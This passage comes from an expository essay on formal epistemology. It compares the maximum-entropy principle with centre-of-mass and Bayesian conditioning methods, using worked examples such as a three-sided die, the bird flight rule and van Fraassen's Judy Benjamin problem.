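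The answer of 0.3 in the running example depends on this pull towards one half, which concentrates the worlds near the upper limit. The proof of Eric's 0.8 needs only that a world's weight does not depend on which patient is Eric, and many unequal weightings satisfy that condition. Opus's 0.9 depends on the weighting more than Eric's 0.8 does, but less than the 0.3 does. It would change under a prior that linked large noses to swimming, although Bacchus and colleagues report that results of this kind hold for some non-uniform priors. A reasoner can therefore reject equal weights and keep the most intuitive answers, but would then have no reason to accept figures like the 0.623 probability of jaundice for a patient about whom nothing is known.

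Equal weights also prevent a reasoner from using observed cases to learn about unobserved ones. As *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* points out, a reasoner who gives every sequence of binary results the same probability will predict each new result with probability 1/2, whatever the earlier results were.

The counting argument is also not entirely independent of the principle it supports. The uniform distribution over worlds is itself the maximum-entropy distribution over worlds, so someone who doubts that ignorance calls for equal probabilities has no more reason to accept them for worlds than for atoms. The theorem does show that the two commitments lead to the same result, which is useful to people who already find equal weights natural. But it assumes that the constraints describe shares of a population. Someone whose constraints are their own degrees of belief,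 as Paris intends, would have to imagine a large population in which those beliefs hold as frequencies.

Treating possibilities evenly still requires deciding which possibilities to count. In the group of ten, "no members have p" covers one world and "three members have p" covers 120. A reasoner who gives these two cases equal weight, instead of weighting them by their number of worlds, will believe much less strongly that Carol has p.

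## Conditioning on a prior and getting a different answer

Suppose a reasoner starts out thinking it equally likely that 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to 10 of the group's ten members have p. Learning that at most 30% have it leaves four cases, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are still equally likely. Carol's chances of having p in these cases are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the reasoner's degree of belief that she has it is their average, 0.15. Counting worlds gave 0.261 for the same group. Both reasoners condition correctly on the same fact, so the whole difference comes from the prior.

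### What the prior covers

Halpern and Koller point out that people use "probabilistic inference" for two different activities: conditioning a prior on events, and drawing conclusions from a list of assertions about probabilities alone. Maximum entropy is a method for the second. To answer the same questions, a Bayesian has to turn each assertion into an event, which means choosing a prior that covers both the cases where the assertion is true and the cases where it is false. There are at least three ways to do this.

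The cases can be whole populations. Random worlds gives the same prior probability to each of the K^N ways to assign K atoms to N individuals, so conditioning reduces to counting the worlds that remain.

The cases can also be probability functions. Each function is a hypothesis about objective chances or long-run frequencies, and "p has probability at most 0.3" is true of some of them. With two atoms the functions form a line segment, with three a triangle and with four a tetrahedron. The simplest prior is uniform over this shape. The degree of belief in a statement is the average probability the functions give it, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each function is.

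Finally, a reasoner can split a function into separate parameters and give each its own prior. For birds and flight, the parameters are the proportion of birds, the share of birds that fly and the share of other creatures that fly. This suits someone who thinks unrelated mechanisms determine the three numbers. (The random-propensities variant of world counting also gives each property an unknown rate of its own.) Flat, independent priors on all three differ from an even spread over the tetrahedron, which makes the two flight rates flat and independent but gives the proportion of birds, t, a density of 6t(1 − t), which favours middling values.

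### The centre of mass as a Bayesian answer

Conditioning an even prior over probability functions on a knowledge base gives an even distribution over the functions that fit it. Averaging these functions gives the centre of mass, so a Bayesian with that prior would use this inference process.

Landes and Masterton, in *Invariant Equivocation* (2016), found that the centre of mass is also a maximum-entropy method. Masterton had earlier proposed that a reasoner should spread probability over the probability functions that fit the constraints, choosing the spread with the greatest entropy, and believe its average. That spread is the even one, so he had been recommending the centre of mass without knowing it. On this view, the standard maximum-entropy process maximises entropy over the atoms, while the centre of mass maximises it over hypotheses about the atoms' chances.

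This causes trouble for someone who maximises entropy over the atoms. If they add hypotheses about chances to their language and maximise entropy there too, their answers change to those of the centre of mass, although they have learned nothing. The centre-of-mass answers stay the same when the reasoner adds further levels of hypotheses about hypotheses, but they can change when unrelated propositions are added. Landes and Masterton score the two methods as level, at 1:1.

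The calculations are simple for small problems. If we know only that the probability of p is at most 0.3, the probability functions that satisfy this constraint form a segment from 0 to 0.3, with midpoint 0.15.

Now suppose that p and q each have probability 0.8, and let x be the probability that both are true. Each atom in which only one is true has probability 0.8 − x, and the atom in which neither is true has probability x − 0.6. None of these can be negative, so x lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the centre of mass is at x = 0.70. Maximum entropy gives x = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

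For a three-sided die whose average roll is 2.5, the possible probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 lie on the line from (0.25, 0, 0.75) to (0, 0.5, 0.5). The midpoint is (0.125, 0.25, 0.625). Maximum entropy gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616), in which each probability is 2.3 times the one before.

In the last query, we are told that 80% of birds fly and want the probability that a creature is a bird. The probability functions that satisfy this rule form a triangle. At one corner every creature is a bird, and at the other two there are no birds. The answer is the centre of the triangle, which is the average of its corners, so the probability of "bird" is 1/3.

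| What is known | Query | Maximum entropy | Centre of mass | Even prior, conditioned on the known quantity as a variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(p) is at most 0.3 | p | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| P(p) = P(q) = 0.8 | p and q | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A three-sided die has mean 2.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 |
| P(q given p) = 0.8 | p | 0.452 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
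| P(heads) is at least 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If the constraints describe shares of a large population, random worlds agrees with the maximum-entropy column.

The two inequalities produce the widest gaps, for a reason that Landes and Masterton prove in general. Mixing any other probability function with the uniform one raises its entropy. So if the uniform function does not fit the knowledge base, the maximum-entropy function lies on the edge of the permitted set, as close to uniform as the constraints allow. The centre of mass lies inside the set, so if the set has the same dimension as the set of all probability functions, the maximum-entropy function and the centre of mass agree only when the centre of mass is uniform.

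They think that an estimate of a chance should usually lie inside the permitted range rather than at its edge. Their example of using a prior is a coin from one of 52 machines. One machine makes coins whose chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52, another between 0.54 and 0.72, and the other fifty between 0.68 and 0.84. Given only the overall range of 0.48 to 0.84, maximum entropy gives 0.5. A prior that gives each machine probability 1/52, spread evenly over that machine's range, gives 0.7525. Most of the gap comes from leaving the machines out of the knowledge base, and adding them raises the maximum-entropy answer to 0.674. The rest remains because maximum entropy takes the lowest permitted chance of heads for each of the 51 biased machines.

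Conditioning also gives a single answer for some knowledge bases containing "or" where maximum entropy does not. If the chance of p is either 0.3 or 0.7, weighting the two equally gives 0.5. This is not one of the permitted chances, but Landes and Masterton do not regard that as a serious flaw.

### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

In the table, the bird rule is the only case where the last two columns differ, though both start from the same even prior. A continuous prior gives probability zero to the event that exactly 80% of birds fly, so conditioning by rescaling would mean dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to condition on a slightly weaker event that has positive probability and take the limit as it tightens, but the answer depends on how we weaken the condition.

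One way to condition on 80% of birds flying is to require that the share of birds that fly is between 0.79 and 0.81, and then narrow the interval around 0.8. Under the even prior, this share is independent of the proportion t of individuals that are birds, so conditioning on it leaves the density of t at 6t(1 − t), which has mean 1/2.

The other way uses the linear form of the rule, which requires the probability of "bird and flies" to be within 0.01 of 0.8 times the probability of "bird". This is much easier to satisfy when birds are rare. If fewer than 1% of creatures are birds, it holds whatever share of them fly. Functions with few birds therefore keep more of their weight, in inverse proportion to t, and the density becomes 2(1 − t), with an average of 1/3.

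Probabilists call this effect the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Which answer is right depends on what the reasoner has observed. Someone who has watched a lot of birds knows the share that fly to within a margin that doesn't depend on how common birds are, and should answer 1/2. Separate flat priors on the three parameters give the same answer, which also meets the objection that a rule about how birds behave should not affect how many there are. But 1/2 is only the average of the prior, so it is not evidence about real birds either.

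Maximum entropy gives 0.452 in both cases, because the sets of functions that satisfy the two weakened conditions shrink to the same set. The centre of mass gives 1/2 for every interval around 0.8, however narrow, but jumps to 1/3 when the interval becomes the single value 0.8, so it violates the principle of continuity.

### The coin that is at least as likely to land heads

The last row of the table is the coin example that critics used against the principle of obstinacy, preferring 3/4 to maximum entropy's 1/2.

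In *What You See Is What You Get*, Paris suggests that these critics want to minimise the squared difference between the true probability and an estimate of it. If every chance from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the expected squared error is 1/48 for an estimate of 3/4 and four times as large for 1/2. But Paris's numbers are degrees of belief, not estimates. Paris also credits a referee with the point that someone who gives heads 1/2 also believes that heads is at most as likely as tails, and 1/2 is the only value that satisfies both this and the original constraint.

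The Bayesian calculation explains why both sides seem right. Suppose the reasoner has a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads, and so gives heads probability 1/2. They give only 50% probability to the chance being at least 1/2, so learning that it is eliminates half of their hypotheses and raises their probability of heads to 3/4. Learning the opposite would have lowered it to 1/4, and the two average to 1/2. So "heads has probability at least 1/2" is new information if it describes the coin, but not if it describes the reasoner's own beliefs. Paris's reply is sound for beliefs, but it doesn't help if the constraint comes from someone who has tested the coin.

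Landes and Masterton accept that maximum entropy is the leading candidate for setting common-sense degrees of belief. But many philosophers, including David Lewis, hold that a rational person's beliefs should match the chances as far as they know them, and people trying to do that need an estimate of the chances. Landes and Masterton also note that Paris was somewhat more sympathetic to the centre of mass for this purpose in a 2005 paper.

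The answer 3/4 has a weakness of its own, because it depends on the reasoner's vocabulary. Add the unrelated proposition "it is raining", so that there are four atoms instead of two. The even prior over functions on four atoms gives the chance of heads, x, the density 6x(1 − x) instead of a flat one. Averaging over the part from 1/2 to 1 gives

∫ x · 6x(1 − x) dx ÷ ∫ 6x(1 − x) dx = (11/32) ÷ (1/2) = 11/16

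A second unrelated proposition lowers the answer to 0.637, and with ten it is 0.509. As more are added, it approaches 1/2, the answer the critics rejected.

A Bayesian can avoid this by giving the coin's chance a flat prior directly and treating rain as a separate parameter. Rain then makes no difference, and the answer stays at 3/4. The problem comes from spreading weight evenly over the functions of whatever language the reasoner happens to use, not from conditioning.

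### Exchangeable priors

Priors over populations and priors over probability functions are more closely related than they look. A reasoner regards a series of trials as exchangeable if the probability they give to a sequence of results depends only on how often each result occurs, not on the order. *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy* (Neapolitan and Jiang, 2014) gives the example of ten coin tosses with three heads, where 1000100100 and 1110000000 must have the same probability.

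Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for series of any length, the reasoner assigns the same probabilities as someone who thinks the trials are independent, with fixed but unknown long-run frequencies, and who has a prior over those frequencies. So a prior over populations that ignores which individual is which is equivalent to a prior over probability functions, provided it extends to populations of every size.

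The priors behind the two answers about Carol are both exchangeable. Equal weights on worlds correspond to a prior that puts all its weight on one function, the uniform one. A random-worlds reasoner is therefore certain of the long-run frequencies and never learns about unobserved individuals from observed ones. An even prior over functions corresponds to equal weights on head counts, so in a group of ten each count has probability 1/11. This is why Carol's 0.15 equals the centre of mass.

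The Dirichlet priors lie between these two. Each has one parameter per outcome, which acts like a number of imaginary past observations. If the parameters are a₁, a₂, a₃ with sum M, and the outcomes occur s₁, s₂, s₃ times in N trials, the next trial has outcome i with probability (aᵢ + sᵢ)/(M + N). For a three-sided die, Neapolitan and Jiang suggest setting each parameter to 1 if the die comes from a novelty shop and 50 if it comes from a shop that sells reputable gambling equipment. Setting each parameter to 1 gives the even prior.

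Neapolitan and Jiang use such a die to argue against maximum entropy. A friend has rolled it many times and reports that the average was 2, which is what a fair die would give. Maximum entropy gives each side a probability of 1/3. But an average of 2 only requires sides 1 and 3 to have equal probabilities, between 0 and 0.5, so the probability of 2 can be anything from 0 to 1. Averaging evenly over these possibilities gives sides 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Neapolitan and Jiang find this intuitively appealing, since 2 is the only side whose probability could exceed 0.5. They would use maximum entropy for the die from the gambling shop and the even prior for the one from the novelty shop.

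The arithmetic supports this division. If all three parameters equal a, conditioning on a long-run average of 2 gives side 2 a probability of a/(3a − 1), which is 1/2 for the novelty-shop prior and 0.336 for the gambling-shop prior.

The agreement with maximum entropy at an average of 2 occurs only because the uniform function fits the report. For an average of 2.5, raising the parameters leads to (0.137, 0.226, 0.637), the function with the largest sum of logarithms of its probabilities. The limit centre of mass, which applies the centre of mass to ever larger vocabularies, gives the same answer. Each unrelated proposition added to the vocabulary splits every outcome in two, which has the same effect as doubling the parameters.

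### The conditional limit theorem

The best-known result on when conditioning reproduces maximum entropy is the conditional limit theorem. *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers* (Vasicek, 1980) and *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) prove versions of it. Suppose that independent trials have a common distribution g, and we learn only that some quantity h has the average α over the sample. As the sample grows, the probability that a given trial had outcome x approaches g(x)·e^(λh(x)), rescaled to sum to 1, with λ chosen so that the mean of h is α. Among the distributions t that give h this mean, the limit is the one that minimizes entropy relative to g, the sum of t ln(t/g) over the outcomes. If g is uniform, the limit is the maximum-entropy distribution with that mean.

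The proof idea is the one that made worlds of high entropy dominate. With four rolls of a fair three-sided die averaging 2.5, the total is 10. Either there are two 2s and two 3s, which can happen in six orders, or one 1 and three 3s, which can happen in four. All ten sequences are equally likely, and the first roll is a 1 in one of them. More rolls bring the figures closer to maximum entropy:

| Number of rolls | 1 | 2 | 3 |
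|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.276 | 0.612 |
| Limit | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |

A reasoner who gave the two combinations of counts equal weight, ignoring how many orders produce each, would get the centre-of-mass answer, (0.125, 0.25, 0.625), from just four rolls.

Independence between draws matters too. In a Pólya urn, we draw a ball, then put it back with more balls of the same colour. Early draws therefore influence later ones, though the draws are still exchangeable. Grendar and Niven (2006), in *The Pólya Urn*, proved a conditional limit theorem for this case, in which a different measure of divergence replaces relative entropy. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and we add one extra ball each time, every combination of counts is equally likely, as under the even prior.

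*On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2015), a reply to Neapolitan and Jiang, defends maximum entropy with the same kind of count. In 1,000 rolls, there are more than 10²⁴ times as many sequences with equal numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s as with proportions of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and both average 2. The letter also points out that maximum entropy would give (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) if the friend also reported that the squared rolls averaged 4.5.

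According to the letter, the only real assumption is that all sequences are equally likely beforehand. But that is a very strong assumption, because it amounts to being certain that the die is fair, and the novelty-shop die was meant to be one nobody has reason to think fair. The letter replies that there is also no evidence that all probability functions are equally likely, which is true but favors neither assumption. It also objects that equal weights on counts cannot hold as the number of rolls grows, because the frequencies must settle at the true probabilities. That would be a good objection if we knew the true probabilities. When we don't, the frequencies settle at different values under different hypotheses, so our uncertainty about the hypotheses carries over to the counts.

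The theorem describes only a roll from the sample. If the friend's 1,000 rolls had averaged 2.5, someone certain that the die is fair would think that about 62% of them were 3s, but would still give the next roll a 1/3 probability of being a 3, because independent rolls carry no information about one another. Anyone who wants to use maximum entropy to predict the next roll needs a different prior.

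### A prior that predicts as maximum entropy does

Conditioning can match maximum entropy here only with an odd prior, one that is certain in advance that the average will be 2. With no report about the average, maximum entropy gives side 2 a probability of 1/3. The probability is still 1/3 if the reported average is 2, but it is lower for every other average, such as 0.268 for an average of 2.5. Under conditioning, a reasoner's present probability is the average of the probabilities they would have after each possible report, weighted by how likely each report is. Since none of these probabilities exceeds 1/3, they can average 1/3 only if all the weight is on a reported average of 2.

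Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published a paradox of this kind in 1971. Caticha discusses it for the three-sided die in *Entropic Inference* (2012) and is more optimistic about the method. Caticha blames such paradoxes on a failure to distinguish between types of constraint, and warns against replacing an expected value with a sample average, as we do if we treat the friend's report as a constraint on our own beliefs about the next roll.

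Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, gives an exchangeable prior whose predictions can come close to those of maximum entropy. Its density over the long-run frequencies is roughly proportional to e^(L·H), where H is the entropy of the frequencies and L is a number that the reasoner chooses. With L = 0 the prior is flat, and a large L concentrates it near the uniform distribution. Suppose the reasoner learns an average from N trials and predicts the next one. If L is large and N is much larger still, the prediction approaches the maximum-entropy answer, because the average rules out the distributions that don't fit it and the prior gives the most weight to the remaining one with the greatest entropy. If L is much larger than N, the average makes almost no difference and the prediction stays nearly uniform.

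If the reasoner in the running example learns that the long-run frequency of p is at most 0.3, the probability of p is 0.15 for L = 0, about 0.235 for L = 10 and 0.289 for L = 100. It approaches 0.3 as L grows.

These priors come closer to satisfying Friedman and Shimony's condition as L increases. With L = 100, the prior density at the maximum-entropy function for an average of 2.5 is nearly 400 million times lower than at the uniform function. A reasoner with this prior is almost sure that the die is fair, and gives up that view only because there is so much data.

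Porta Mana uses small samples to show how badly the approximation can fail. If two rolls of an ordinary six-sided die average 5, they total 10, so neither can have been 3 or lower. Maximum entropy nevertheless gives each roll a 13% chance of having been 3 or lower. It also gives a 48% probability of a 6 on the third roll, when most people would still say about 1/6. Conditioning on the prior with L = 50 gives the impossible results zero probability and makes the probabilities for the next roll nearly uniform. The approximation is meaningful only if there are many more observations than possible outcomes.

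Conditioning on a prior can also give the maximum-entropy answer. Suppose a reasoner assumes that they will only ever need the average of one quantity from past trials to predict new ones. A theorem from the 1930s shows that their prior must then be a mixture of distributions of the maximum-entropy form for that quantity. Conditioning on a precise average from a large sample picks out one of these distributions. If the reasoner learns only a range for the average, the result is a mixture of several of them, which differs from the maximum-entropy answer.

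Porta Mana prefers the first route because this assumption is rigid. Suppose a second report gives the average of a different quantity over the same trials. Maximum entropy and the exchangeable prior would both take the new constraint into account. A reasoner who has assumed that the first average is sufficient must either ignore the second when predicting or abandon the assumption.

*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* concludes that maximum entropy works in special circumstances as a shortcut for exact probability calculations, and that this does not depend on a general logic of induction. Porta Mana takes a similar position and doesn't call the result a derivation of the maximum-entropy principle, because it depends on choosing that particular prior. One can repeat the information-theoretic arguments at the level of priors to justify the choice, but they do not fix L or the function around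 which the prior is centred. Logic does not determine which premises we start from, and Porta Mana sees no reason to expect probability theory to determine the prior.

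## Revising beliefs when a new probability is learned

The reasoners so far have mostly started with only a list of constraints, but people who learn a new probability usually have earlier opinions and must decide which ones to change. Hunter distinguishes a static theory, which determines whether the beliefs someone holds at one time fit together, from a dynamic theory, which determines how those beliefs should change. A person who thinks a die is fair can use the probability axioms alone to work out that a roll of one or two has probability 1/3. If they then learn that the expected roll is 4.5, the axioms allow many new probability functions. Hunter regards maximum entropy as a dynamic theory and probability theory as the static theory that goes with it. Hunter thinks some comparisons with other methods go wrong because they match the dynamic part of one theory against the static part of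 another.

### Changing as little as possible

Relative entropy, which appeared in the conditional limit theorem, measures how far one probability function departs from another. If a reasoner moves from the probabilities p to the probabilities p′, it is

Σ p′ᵢ ln(p′ᵢ / pᵢ)

summed over the atoms. It is zero when the two functions are identical and positive otherwise. The updating rule picks, from all the functions that satisfy the new constraint, the one with the smallest relative entropy to the old function. If the old function gives each of m atoms probability 1/m, the relative entropy is ln m − H(p′), so minimising it is the same as maximising entropy. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, concludes that all entropies are relative, even if only to a uniform prior that nobody mentions.

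Suppose the reasoner learns that a statement E is true. All the new probability must then lie on atoms where E holds. The old probability of such an atom is P(E) times its probability given E, so the relative entropy splits into two parts:

Σ p′ᵢ ln(p′ᵢ / P(atom i given E)) − ln P(E)

The second part is a constant, the information in learning E. The first part is the relative entropy between the new function and the old one conditioned on E, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are equal. So the rule gives ordinary conditioning. Peter Williams published this result in 1980, and Caticha thinks it never received the attention it deserved because people did not yet understand entropy as a tool for updating.

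The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had considered evidence that makes nothing certain, such as a glimpse of something by candlelight. Suppose you think a scarf is equally likely to be green or blue, and that 90% of green scarves and 30% of blue ones are wool. The glimpse makes you 80% sure that the scarf is green. Jeffrey's rule changes the probabilities of the colours and leaves everything conditional on a colour alone, so the probability of wool rises from 0.60 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Minimising relative entropy gives the same answer. If the cells of a partition A₁, A₂, … get new probabilities g₁, g₂, …, the relative entropy is

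Σ gⱼ ln(gⱼ / P(Aⱼ)) + Σ gⱼDⱼ

where Dⱼ is the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities inside cell j. The evidence fixes the first sum, and the second is smallest when nothing changes inside any cell. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) accordingly describes the three rules as successive generalisations, from conditioning to Jeffrey's rule to minimum relative entropy. According to *Maximum Entropy Applied to Inductive Logic and Reasoning*, Stefan Lukits showed in 2015 that the last of these also covers a further rule known as Wagner conditioning.

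Jeffrey's rule also has counterexamples. Hunter reports one from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which you learn that a coin's physical probability of landing heads on the next flip is 2/3. Seeing the coin land heads would tell you little about where it came from, but learning that it is biased is a good reason to doubt that it came from the US mint, even supposing it will land heads. Jeffrey's rule nevertheless leaves the probability that it came from the mint, given heads, unchanged.

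In Hunter's other case, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a princess is behind the other. The chooser hears growling and becomes 80% sure that the tiger is behind door 1. The probability that they will open door 1, given that the tiger is there, ought to fall, because their choice depends on what they believe, not on where the tiger is. Hunter thinks a supporter of maximum entropy has a plausible response but does not say what it is. In both cases, the new probability is itself a fact about the world (the coin's bias or the chooser's state of mind) that the atoms leave out.

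### Judy Benjamin's radio message

The simplest new information that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule covers is a conditional probability. In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, van Fraassen (1981) applied the relative-entropy rule to an example of this, a year after presenting the rule sympathetically. Judy Benjamin, a character from the film *Private Benjamin*, is lost with her patrol during war games between her own Blue Army and the Red Army. Each army's territory consists of a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and Judy gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. Her headquarters then tells her by radio that it does not know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters Company area there. The radio fails before she learns anything more.

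Let b be Judy's new probability of being in Blue territory and r = 1 − b her new probability of being in Red. The relative entropy is

b ln(b / ½) + r ln(r / ½) + r·d

where d is the relative entropy inside Red, as the split there goes from half and half to three quarters and one quarter:

d = ¾ ln(¾ / ½) + ¼ ln(¼ / ½) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131

Setting the slope to zero gives ln(r/b) = −d, so the odds of Red to Blue are e^(−0.131), or 0.877 to 1. The probability of Blue therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.533, and the two Red areas have probabilities 0.351 and 0.117.

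The rule makes Judy more confident that she is in Blue, even though headquarters told her nothing about Blue. Changing the split within Red adds d times the probability of Red to the relative entropy, so the rule lowers the total by moving a little probability to Blue. The reduction is small, from 0.0654 if Blue stays at 1/2 to 0.0633. The bird rule's 0.452 has the same cause.

The more lopsided the announced split, the larger the effect, and it does not matter which Red area the message favours:

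| Announced probability of the Headquarters area, given Red | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 or 3/4 | 0.533 |
| 1/8 or 7/8 | 0.578 |
| 1/100 or 99/100 | 0.654 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.667 |

*Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) shows that when maximum entropy takes account of a conditional probability, it almost always gives the event in the condition less probability than the uniform distribution would. In Judy's case that event is being in Red territory, and van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area was causing her to "indulge in wishful thinking". He put the question to many seminar and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly expected Blue to stay at 1/2, with 3/8 and 1/8 for the Red areas.

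Their answer of 1/2 also has a problem, which van Fraassen reported in a footnote after Williams pointed it out to him. If headquarters had given a probability of 1 instead of 3/4, the message would apparently have meant "you are not in the Red Second Company area". Judy could then condition on that statement, which would give each of the three remaining areas a probability of 1/3 and put Blue at 2/3. A probability of 0 would rule out the other Red area and also put Blue at 2/3. A rule that never moves Blue disagrees with conditioning at 0 and 1, and a rule that makes exceptions for those two values is discontinuous there. Anyone who keeps 1/2 and reads the message as van Fraassen does therefore has to give up either conditioning or continuity. Van Fraassen had begun by criticising the relative-entropy rule, but he saw this argument as the beginnings of a justification for it. In later papers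 he endorsed it as one of a family of acceptable rules.

Not everyone finds the end case clear. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, connects it with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and ask each time how likely heads is. In both puzzles three possibilities remain, two of them on one side of a division that was even at first. Philosophers have argued for years over whether the sleeper should answer 1/2 or 1/3.

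### Conditioning on what headquarters believes

In *Probability Update* (2013, dating from 1997), Grove and Halpern defend the audiences' answer using only conditioning. Van Fraassen had treated the message as an instruction to Judy to make her beliefs fit it. Grove and Halpern think it makes more sense as a true report of what headquarters believes. It cannot be a report of Judy's own beliefs, since she gave the Headquarters area 1/2 when the message arrived.

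Headquarters' beliefs are a probability function on the four areas, but Judy does not know which one. Grove and Halpern suppose that she spreads her probability evenly over all such functions, as in the tetrahedron of the previous section. She trusts headquarters, so her probability for any area is the average of the probabilities that headquarters might have. Before the message, this gives each area 1/4, which matches the story.

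Judy can now condition on the message, which is the event that headquarters' probability for the Headquarters area, given Red, is within some small margin of 3/4. As in the bird example, the even spread makes this conditional probability independent of headquarters' probability for Blue, so the average probability for Blue stays at 1/2 after she learns the message. The same result holds for any figure headquarters might have sent, including 1.

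This answers Williams's point by treating the two messages at the end of the table as different. "We give the Red Second Company area less than 1% of the probability we give Red" leaves Blue at 1/2. "We give the Red Second Company area less than 1%" is easier to satisfy when headquarters thinks Red unlikely, so conditioning on it raises Blue to about 2/3. The same ambiguity gave the bird rule two answers under a single even prior. Grove and Halpern's theorem fits the first message, and van Fraassen's principle about the end case fits the second.

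Besides the even spread, the trust and the margin, Grove and Halpern assume that headquarters thinks in terms of these four areas and could only have sent messages of this form. They call their assumptions quite reasonable but not the only possible ones. The assumption about which messages could have been sent matters a lot. In a simpler version of the story, suppose headquarters knows exactly where Judy is and tells her that she is not in the Red Second Company area. The probability that she is in Blue territory depends on how headquarters chose which area to name, even though the message is the same. If it picked at random from the three areas where she is not, the probability rises to 2/3. If it always names a Red area, the probability stays at 1/2, because it would name the Second Company area for certain if she were in the Red Headquarters area but only half the time if she were in Blue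 territory, which exactly offsets there being two Blue areas.

Going to a larger space does not by itself favour 1/2. Any change of belief that leaves impossible cases impossible is equivalent to conditioning on some message, given suitable assumptions about how likely the message was in each case. The audiences' answer requires the message to be three times as likely if Judy is in the Red Headquarters area as if she is in the Red Second Company area, and twice as likely if she is in Blue. The relative-entropy answer requires the same ratio for Red Headquarters but 2.28 for Blue. So the two camps differ only on how likely headquarters was to send this message to a patrol in Blue, which is not specified in the story.

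Grove and Halpern accept that their approach requires the reasoner to choose a larger space, and that several spaces may seem equally natural but lead to different answers. Minimising relative entropy is mechanical and works in the original space, but they doubt that any satisfactory mechanical rule exists and recommend thinking about where the information came from. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* argues that Jeffrey's rule can handle the case after all. But Jeffrey's rule needs a new probability for every cell, and headquarters supplied only a ratio, so the new probability of Blue has to be justified some other way.

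### When the relative-entropy answer is right

Suppose an aircraft drops 1,000 patrols at random over the four areas, and we learn that exactly three quarters of those that landed in Red are in the Headquarters area. The conditional limit theorem applies, and the most likely number in Blue is about 533, which is nearly nine times as probable as 500. A lopsided split is more likely to occur by chance among a few patrols than among many, so learning of one is evidence that fewer patrols landed in Red.

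Here the shift to Blue is a correct inference that most people would miss. But Judy's message concerns one patrol, and nothing in the story suggests that 3/4 comes from a count.

Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, defends the relative-entropy answer for Judy herself. Lukits argues that an intuitive approach to her case supports this answer, which is surprising because independence assumptions seemed bound to favour the critics. Lukits also argues that the critics apply those assumptions improperly. Nobody can simply assume that Blue is independent of the split inside Red, because the two are dependent with 1,000 patrols. But Grove and Halpern derive the independence from Judy's uniform prior over headquarters' possible beliefs, so a defender of relative entropy has to find fault with that prior or with their reading of the message.

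Much also depends on why Judy gave Blue 1/2. If she was merely ignorant, the 1/2 is a default that new information can shift. If she knows the pilot tossed a fair coin to choose between the two territories, then on Paris's view that fact belongs in the knowledge base alongside the message. The maximum-entropy function satisfying both constraints then keeps Blue at 1/2 and gives the Red areas 3/8 and 1/8, as the audiences wanted.

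A reasoner who updates one step at a time may not keep Blue at 1/2. If Judy hears the message first and then learns about the coin, she ends up at 1/2. If she learns about the coin first and then minimises relative entropy subject to the message alone, she ends up at 0.533, because the rule uses only her current probabilities and not her reason for giving Blue 1/2. To avoid this, she has to apply her earlier constraints together with the new one. But holding Blue at 1/2 is only right if the message is not evidence about how the coin fell. Had she learned for certain that she was not in the Red Second Company area, conditioning would have raised the probability that the coin sent her to Blue, even if the coin was fair.

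### Learning what you could have predicted

Van Fraassen's example also gives a short version of Friedman and Shimony's objection, which the previous section illustrated with the three-sided die. In the table, an announced figure of 1/2 leaves the probability of Blue unchanged, and every other figure raises it. Suppose Judy knows that a message of this kind is coming but not what the figure will be. If she updates by conditioning, her present probability of 1/2 for Blue must equal the average of her possible later probabilities, which can happen here only if she is already certain that the figure will be 1/2.

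Grove and Halpern ask whether Judy Benjamin should raise her probability for Blue before she hears the message. That would not help, because the rule multiplies the odds on Blue by e^d whatever they were. If she moves to 0.533 in advance, a message of 3/4 still takes her to 0.565. The message raises any probability for Blue strictly between 0 and 1.

The mismatch can cost her money. Suppose she knows that the figure will be 1/4 or 3/4. She thinks 0.50 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if she is in Blue, so she sells one to a bookmaker at that price. After the message she thinks 0.533 is fair and buys the ticket back. She has lost 0.033, whichever message she received and wherever she is.

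It can also make her avoid free information. She now values the ticket at 0.50, so she would choose a sure 0.52 over it, but she knows that after the message she will choose the ticket. She would therefore pay up to 0.02 to keep the radio off. The value of learning theorem rules this out for people who update by conditioning, and *Maximum Entropy Applied to Inductive Logic and Reasoning* notes that Patryk Dziurosz-Serafinowicz has examined the theorem for relative-entropy updating.

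Friedman and Shimony's example was physical, and Friedman (1973) restates it in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* for a system with n energy levels. Someone who knows only the levels gives each one probability 1/n. If they then learn that the expected energy is e, the probabilities tilt exponentially towards the higher or lower levels. Here the required certainty is that e will be the plain average of the levels, which physically means that the system's surroundings are infinitely hot.

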